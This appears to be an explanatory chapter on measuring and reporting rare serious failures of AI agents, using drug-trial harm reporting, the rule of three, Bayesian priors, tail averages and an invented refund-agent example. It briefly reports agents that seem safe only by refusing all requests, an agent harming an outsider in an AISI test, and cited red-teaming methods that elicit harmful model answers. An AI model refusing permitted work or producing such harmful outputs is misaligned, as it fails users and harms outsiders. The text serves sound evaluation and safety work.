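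An agent can look safe by refusing to act, even when refusing helps nobody. Shang and colleagues wrote paired scenarios, with a safe way to do what the user asked in one version and no safe way in the other. Leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when a safe way existed and in 27% to 40% when none did. They rarely refused when they could help safely. Testing both versions identifies agents that avoid harm only by refusing everything, as well as agents that carry out every request.

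These are good reasons to compare an agent's failures with those of its comparator instead of demanding perfection. But the comparison requires measuring the comparator's failure rate, not assuming that people do worse. It should also account for how failures spread. An employee who misunderstands a new rule may make a few mistakes before a colleague notices, while an agent that misunderstands it may repeat the mistake in every case it handles that day.

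It also matters who takes the risk and who benefits. Patients can agree to an operation that occasionally kills because it improves their chance of survival. The software maintainer in the AISI test had not agreed to take part and had nothing to gain. An agent's successes for its owner do not compensate the outsiders it harms, so an evaluator should report that harm separately.

Sometimes the buyer can limit the worst outcome without giving up the agent. Suppose Q prevents 50 wrong payments a year, which the shop values at $200 each, or $10,000. But each year it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting all the shop's records, a $5 million loss that would put the shop out of business. That is an expected loss of $5,000 a year, so Q is worth a net $5,000 a year on average, but the owner could reasonably refuse the risk. If the shop keeps a daily backup that the agent cannot reach, the worst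 case becomes the loss of one day's records, and the shop can use Q to avoid the 50 wrong payments.

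## Estimating and reporting rare serious failures

An owner who can limit the damage from a serious failure still needs to know how often such failures happen. A test of a few hundred runs gives only a rough answer. The evaluator can make that roughness visible in five steps:

1. Define serious failures before testing.
2. Count them in every run, including runs that the average score leaves out.
3. State the rate with an upper limit, even if no failure occurred.
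4. Describe how bad each failure was and who suffered from it.
5. Set a limit on serious failures that a high average cannot offset.

### What drug trials report about harm

Drug researchers have used similar rules for decades. *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), a guideline from ICH, an international body that aligns countries' drug regulations, defines a serious adverse event by its outcome. An event is serious if it kills the patient, puts the patient's life at risk at the time, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability, or causes a birth defect. An event that needs treatment to prevent one of these outcomes usually counts too. "Severe" describes intensity, so a very painful headache can be severe without being serious.

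The shop can also define serious failures by outcome, such as money going to the wrong person. Anyone can check the ledger for that, but people may disagree about what counts as a "bad payment error".

Clinical trial staff record adverse events whether or not they think the drug caused them, and judge the cause separately. If a customer's money goes missing after an agent's run, the shop should likewise record the loss before finding out whether the agent or the bank was at fault.

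Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023), in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, explain how a trial report should present harms alongside benefits. Most of their advice carries over to agents:

| Advice for a drug trial | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| Say in advance which harms staff will look for, how and when | List the serious failures and the check for each before the first run |
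| Report zero events if nobody had the harm | Write "0 wrong payments in 400 runs" |
| Give the number of patients analysed and any exclusions | Give the number of runs started, scored and discarded |
| Report harms from the run-in period | Report failures from pilot runs |
| Don't omit harms because they affected few patients | List every serious failure, however rare |
| Avoid the word "safe" | Give the count and the upper limit |

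Some trial reports mention only harms that affected at least 5% of patients. With that threshold, the shop would leave out Q's wrong payments, which occurred in 0.5% of runs.

Some drug trials begin with a run-in period in which everyone takes the drug. Researchers then exclude the patients it harms, which makes the drug look less harmful in the main trial. An evaluator could make an agent look more dependable in the same way, by starting a new count whenever it fails. An agent that pays the wrong person in 1 case in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a mistake, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. A new count is reasonable after a real change to the agent, but the earlier failures should stay in the record.

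The timing of the checks matters too. The blood thinner heparin can cause a dangerous clotting disorder, usually 5 to 14 days after treatment starts. Junqueira and colleagues describe a trial that looked for it only during the first five days after surgery, so it could have missed most cases. For the same reason, a shop may need to watch for wrong payments long after it has stopped watching for reopened cases.

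Researchers don't always follow reporting guidelines. In reviews covering 522 trials, between 9% and 69% of trials reported each item on the previous version of the harms checklist. Junqueira and colleagues also cite evidence that more than half of the deaths and suicides in trials of psychiatric drugs were missing from the published reports.

### Reporting failures quickly and watching after approval

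Some harms are too urgent to leave until the final report. When a drug may have caused an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, ICH gives the company seven days from learning of it to tell regulators, and another eight to send a fuller report. Other serious, unexpected reactions must be reported within 15 days. The first report needs only a patient, a suspected drug, a source and a description of the event. For an agent, the shop would record the case, the exact version of the model and its instructions, who noticed the failure and what happened.

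Drug trials are usually too small and too short to reveal every rare harm, so companies and regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. ICH (2025) has a separate standard for these later reports. One such study, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, followed 1,250 patients who took a painkiller and explains that seeing no liver events among them would have given 95% confidence that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. The researchers expected some liver events anyway, so they added comparison groups to judge whether the drug raised the rate. A shop that uses an agent could similarly keep sending some cases to employees and compare the two rates of wrong payments.

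### The rule of three

The figure of 2.4 per 1,000 comes from a simple calculation. If the probability of a serious failure is p in every run and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had performed more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a more general formula for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

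Agent P made no wrong payments in 400 runs, which shows only that its true error rate is probably below 3/400, or 0.75%. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would make no wrong payments in 400 runs 13% of the time.

The multiplier rises to about 4.7 for one failure and 6.3 for two. Q made two wrong payments, so its observed rate is 0.5% and its upper limit is about 1.6%.

The results don't show that the agents differ. If both had the same true rate of wrong payments, the two in their 800 combined runs would come from the same agent half the time, so p = 0.50. If P still had none, Q would need six wrong payments for the p-value to fall below 0.05. At Q's observed rate, that would take about 1,200 runs of each agent.

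Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a serious failure, which would cost $15,000 with P at $0.50 a run. The agent also needs a true rate well below that limit to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 would pass only 22% of the time.

Testing alone cannot establish the low failure rates that some industries require. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers also have to rely on other evidence, such as backup systems and analysis of how parts fail.

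### When runs are not independent

The rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. The test can mix easy and hard cases if each case is drawn at random from the real workload. The result then applies to that workload and that version of the agent.

Repeating the same cases can give less evidence about rare failures than running new ones. Suppose the 400 runs consist of 80 cases with five runs each, and P pays the wrong person only when two customers have the same name. If none of the 80 cases involves such customers, repeating them won't expose this fault. The upper limit is then 3/80, or 3.75%, five times the limit for 400 independent runs.

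When repeated runs are only partly alike, a common approximation uses the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that comes from differences between cases:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

Here m is the number of runs per case. With five runs per case and an ICC of 0.5, 400 runs count as 133 independent runs, and the upper limit is 2.25%. The evaluator cannot estimate the ICC of a failure that has never occurred, so it is best to report the number of different cases alongside the number of runs, and to test for rare failures by running many cases once each.

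Independence also doesn't ensure that anyone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

### Estimating the rate of a failure nobody has seen

An upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate. Suppose the shop uses P's upper limit of 0.75% as its rate of wrong payments but uses Q's observed rate of 0.5%. At $200 per wrong payment, P's mistakes then appear to cost $1.50 a case and Q's $1.00. This would penalise P for failures it might have, and lead the shop to choose Q even though only Q had made wrong payments.

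Drug regulators' guidance produces a similar oddity. It tells companies to use the rule of three to estimate the frequency of a side effect that first appears after approval. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make the effect look more common than it is. In a trial of 400 patients, a side effect that appeared once has an observed rate of 0.25%, but the rule of three gives 0.75% for one that never appeared.

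Adding upper limits together also exaggerates the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that combining them compounds their pessimism. If the shop lists ten kinds of serious failure and sees none in 400 runs, each kind has an upper limit of 0.75%, and the ten limits add up to 7.5%. But the upper limit for a run having any of the ten is also 0.75%, because none of the 400 runs had a serious failure of any listed kind.

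A Bayesian estimate avoids these problems but requires a prior, a distribution that describes what the shop believed about the rate before the test. With a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, the estimate after n clean runs is:

estimated rate = a / (a + b + n)

For P's 400 clean runs, three possible priors give different answers:

| Prior | Estimated rate | 95% upper limit | Cost per case at $200 per failure |
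|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: all rates equally likely (a = b = 1) | 0.25% | 0.74% | $0.50 |
| Jeffreys: more weight on rates near 0% and 100% (a = b = 0.5) | 0.12% | 0.48% | $0.25 |
| Based on similar agents: about 1 failure in 1,000 (a = 1, b = 999) | 0.07% | 0.21% | $0.14 |

People often describe the uniform and Jeffreys priors as uninformative, yet one gives an estimate twice as large as the other. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that only two of the common uninformative priors, including the uniform, agree with the rule of three. A third common choice, a = b = 0, gives an estimate of exactly zero when there are no failures, which is overconfident.

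*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information, because cautious priors and upper limits can backfire in later calculations. It advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative". This is sound if there is relevant evidence, such as records from an earlier version of the same agent. But a developer could choose an optimistic prior to make a new agent look harmless, so the evaluator should fix the prior before testing and also report the result with a uniform prior.

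The prior can affect the choice between P and Q. If the shop uses the same prior for both, Q's estimated rate exceeds P's by 2 / (a + b + 400). With a uniform prior, the difference is 0.50 percentage points. If the shop's earlier evidence is equivalent to more than about 1,800 runs, two failures in 400 look more like chance than a difference between the agents. The difference in estimated rates then falls below 0.09 points, and Q has the higher expected net benefit before any cases reopen, even with wrong payments valued at −20.

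### The tail average

A failure rate treats all serious failures alike. The tail average, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), takes account of their size by averaging the results of the worst runs. If the evaluator sorts N runs from worst to best and wants the average of the worst share α, then:

tail average = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_m) / m, where m = αN

The worst 1% of Q's 400 runs is four runs. With wrong payments valued at −20, two of the four score −20 and the other two score 0, so the average is −10. The worst 5% is 20 runs, and their average is −40/20 = −2. Both of P's tail averages are 0, but only because no wrong payment occurred in its 400 runs. Calculating the same averages at each agent's upper limit shows how much worse they could be:

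| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1%, observed | 0 | −10 |
| Worst 1%, at the upper limit of the failure rate | −15 | −20 |
| Worst 5%, observed | 0 | −2 |
| Worst 5%, at the upper limit of the failure rate | −3 | −6.3 |

If failures are much rarer than the share of worst runs being averaged, harmless runs dilute them. For example, a wrong payment in 1 case in 10,000 lowers the average of the worst 1% by only 0.2. Tied scores can also affect the result, because some formulas average every run that scores at or below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0, such a formula would include all 30 of Q's runs in states D and E and give −1.3 instead of −2.

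*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used the tail average to compare 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges rated each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The researchers combined the ratings into one risk score, where higher is worse, and averaged the worst 5% of answers, about 45 per model. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher average risk than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower tail average (3.50 against 3.78).

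One proposal is to admit only models whose tail average is below a chosen limit. A limit of 3.6 would admit Gemini 1.5 Pro and exclude Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though Claude has the lower average risk. But their difference in tail average may be due to chance, since some models with similar tail averages were statistically indistinguishable. Only these two models swapped places when ranked by tail average instead of mean, so the tail average added little to the comparison in this test.

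Abhishek and colleagues caution that their scores do not estimate rates of real-world harm, and that a model may score well by refusing to answer. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first. Each model's tail shows which prompts it handled worst, not how often it would fail if someone repeated the same prompt.

### Learning more from fewer runs

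Testing directly for rare failures can take tens of thousands of runs, so researchers have looked for ways to learn about them with less testing. Most of this work covers single answers from language models, so its results may not apply to agents that work for many steps.

**Importance sampling.** The evaluator makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model internally so that it gives harmful answers more often, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

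estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here k is the number of answers, h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models would write x. Suppose 50 of the altered model's 500 answers are harmful, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

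In tests on small open models, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It needs access to the model's internal workings, a reliable judge, and an altered model that fails in the same ways as the original. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request but excluded requests with no harmful answers in those samples, so the check provides little evidence about accuracy at the lowest rates.

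The same experiments show why testing one wording of a request is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful first answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 attempts at each. Rewording one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

A shop with no access to the model can apply the idea when choosing which cases to test. Suppose it believes that the agent makes wrong payments only when customers' names are easily confused, as they are in 2% of its cases. If the agent handles 600 such cases without a wrong payment, its error rate on them is probably below 0.5%, so its overall error rate is below 0.5% × 2%, or 1 in 10,000. Direct testing would take 30,000 runs. The smaller test relies entirely on the belief that no wrong payments happen in the other 98% of cases.

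**Extrapolating from the most extreme scores.** Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each request is to produce a bad answer, even if none has appeared yet. They then fit a line to the ten riskiest requests and extend it to much larger numbers of requests. If P_n is the probability of a bad answer from the riskiest of n requests, their model is:

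−ln P_n = A × n^(−c)

The constants A and c come from the fitted line. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.1% chance of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The left-hand side then falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Each further tenfold increase in requests lowers it by another third, to 3.1 and then 2.0, so the forecast is about 5% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

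When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the settings in their main test of the riskiest request, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The approach assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones and that the pattern among the riskiest requests continues. People who deliberately look for weaknesses may break the first assumption by changing their requests, and the approach would miss a failure with a completely different cause.

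**Repeating selected prompts.** Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts five times each on two small models, and then 150 times each in a separate test. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers was 7.50% with five runs per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554.

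The researchers trained a program on the five-run results to predict which apparently clean prompts would fail later. The 10% it ranked riskiest contained 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for the other model, Gemma 3n E4B. Simply choosing prompts that resembled known failures worked almost as well for Qwen.

The method assumes that similar prompts fail for similar reasons and that runs are independent. About three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures lay outside the top 10%, and Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low risk score does not show that a prompt is safe. The AI judge agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of answers, and one false alarm among 150 answers is enough to create an apparent hidden failure. A shop could use this method to find faults to fix, but the failure rate among the chosen cases would overstate the rate across all its cases.

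### Three ways to decide

The shop still has to turn this evidence into a choice. Three rules give different results, using value weights and grades after 30 days where the rule needs them:

| Rule | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Value a wrong payment at −20 and choose the higher average | 0.742: chosen | 0.706 |
| Allow at most 1 wrong payment per 1,000 cases | Unproven: the rate could be as high as 0.75% | Unproven: 0.5% observed, and it could be as high as 1.6% |
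| Require the worst 1% of runs to average at least −5 | 0: passes | −10: fails |

Giving serious failures a large negative weight lets the shop consider benefits and harms together, and it works well when the same people receive both. But it also lets enough good results offset any number of failures, even when the people harmed get none of the benefit. The result also depends on the size of the weight, which managers and customers dispute.

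A hard limit on the rate prevents that trade and is easy to understand. Its main weakness is that it can exclude an agent that makes fewer wrong payments than employees do, as a ban on any agent that has ever failed can. The shop can avoid this by setting the limit below the employees' measured rate, but not so low that it excludes every agent that improves on it.

Someone also has to decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. An agent needs about 3,000 runs without a serious failure to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, and P has had only 400. Q's two failures don't prove that it exceeds the limit either, because an agent with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have at least two failures in 400 runs about 6% of the time. The shop therefore rejects both agents if the developer has to prove that an agent meets the limit, but both remain available if the shop has to prove that it doesn't.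 Since a wrong payment may be impossible to recover, the developer should have to prove that an agent meets the limit before it pays anyone without supervision.

A limit on the tail average accounts for the size of failures, which helps when losses range from $20 to $20,000. But the average depends on the worst runs, for which the shop has the least evidence. Only four runs determine the average of Q's worst 1%, and one more wrong payment would change it from −10 to −15. The limit can also miss an extremely rare disaster. A failure valued at −1,000 that happens once in 100,000 cases lowers the average of the worst 1% by only 1, so an agent with no other failures would pass.

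A hard limit on the rate of wrong refunds is the best starting point because the failure is easy to recognise and similar each time. The shop can then choose the agent with the highest expected net benefit among those that meet the limit. Until an agent meets it, an employee can check every payment before approving it and record each wrong one the agent proposes. If P's version and workload stay the same, 2,600 more clean cases would bring its total to 3,000, which would take about three months at 10,000 cases a year.

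### A report form for the refund agents

This form for the invented example assumes that the shop discarded no runs and used a different case for each run. It gives the results for serious failures before the average value so a good average does not distract readers from them.

| Item | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious failure, defined before testing** | Money paid to the wrong person | Money paid to the wrong person |
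| **Runs started / scored / discarded** | 400 / 400 / 0 | 400 / 400 / 0 |
| **Different cases tested** | 400 | 400 |
| **Where the shop looked for harm** | Payment ledger, order records, outgoing mail | Payment ledger, order records, outgoing mail |
| **Follow-up** | 30 days | 30 days |
| **Serious failures seen** | 0 | 2 |
| **Observed rate** | 0% | 0.5% |
| **95% upper limit** | 0.75% | 1.6% |
| **Wrong payments stopped in time** | Not recorded | Not recorded |
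| **What happened** | No serious failure seen | Two payments to the wrong person; the shop may not recover the money |
| **Value of each failure** | −20 (managers), −5 (customers) | −20 (managers), −5 (customers) |
| **Average of worst 1% / worst 5%, failures at −20** | 0 / 0, because no failure occurred | −10 / −2 |
| **Limit: 1 wrong payment per 1,000 cases** | Not yet shown | Not yet shown |
| **Average value per case, failures at −20** | 0.742 | 0.706 |
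| **Cost per case** | $0.50 | $1.20 |
| **Net benefit per case at a $10 threshold** | $6.92 | $5.86 |
| **Decision** | Use with an employee approving every payment; review after 2,600 more cases | Do not use; test again if the developers fix the fault |
| **If a wrong payment occurs** | Tell the manager and the affected customers the same day; stop and investigate | Not applicable |
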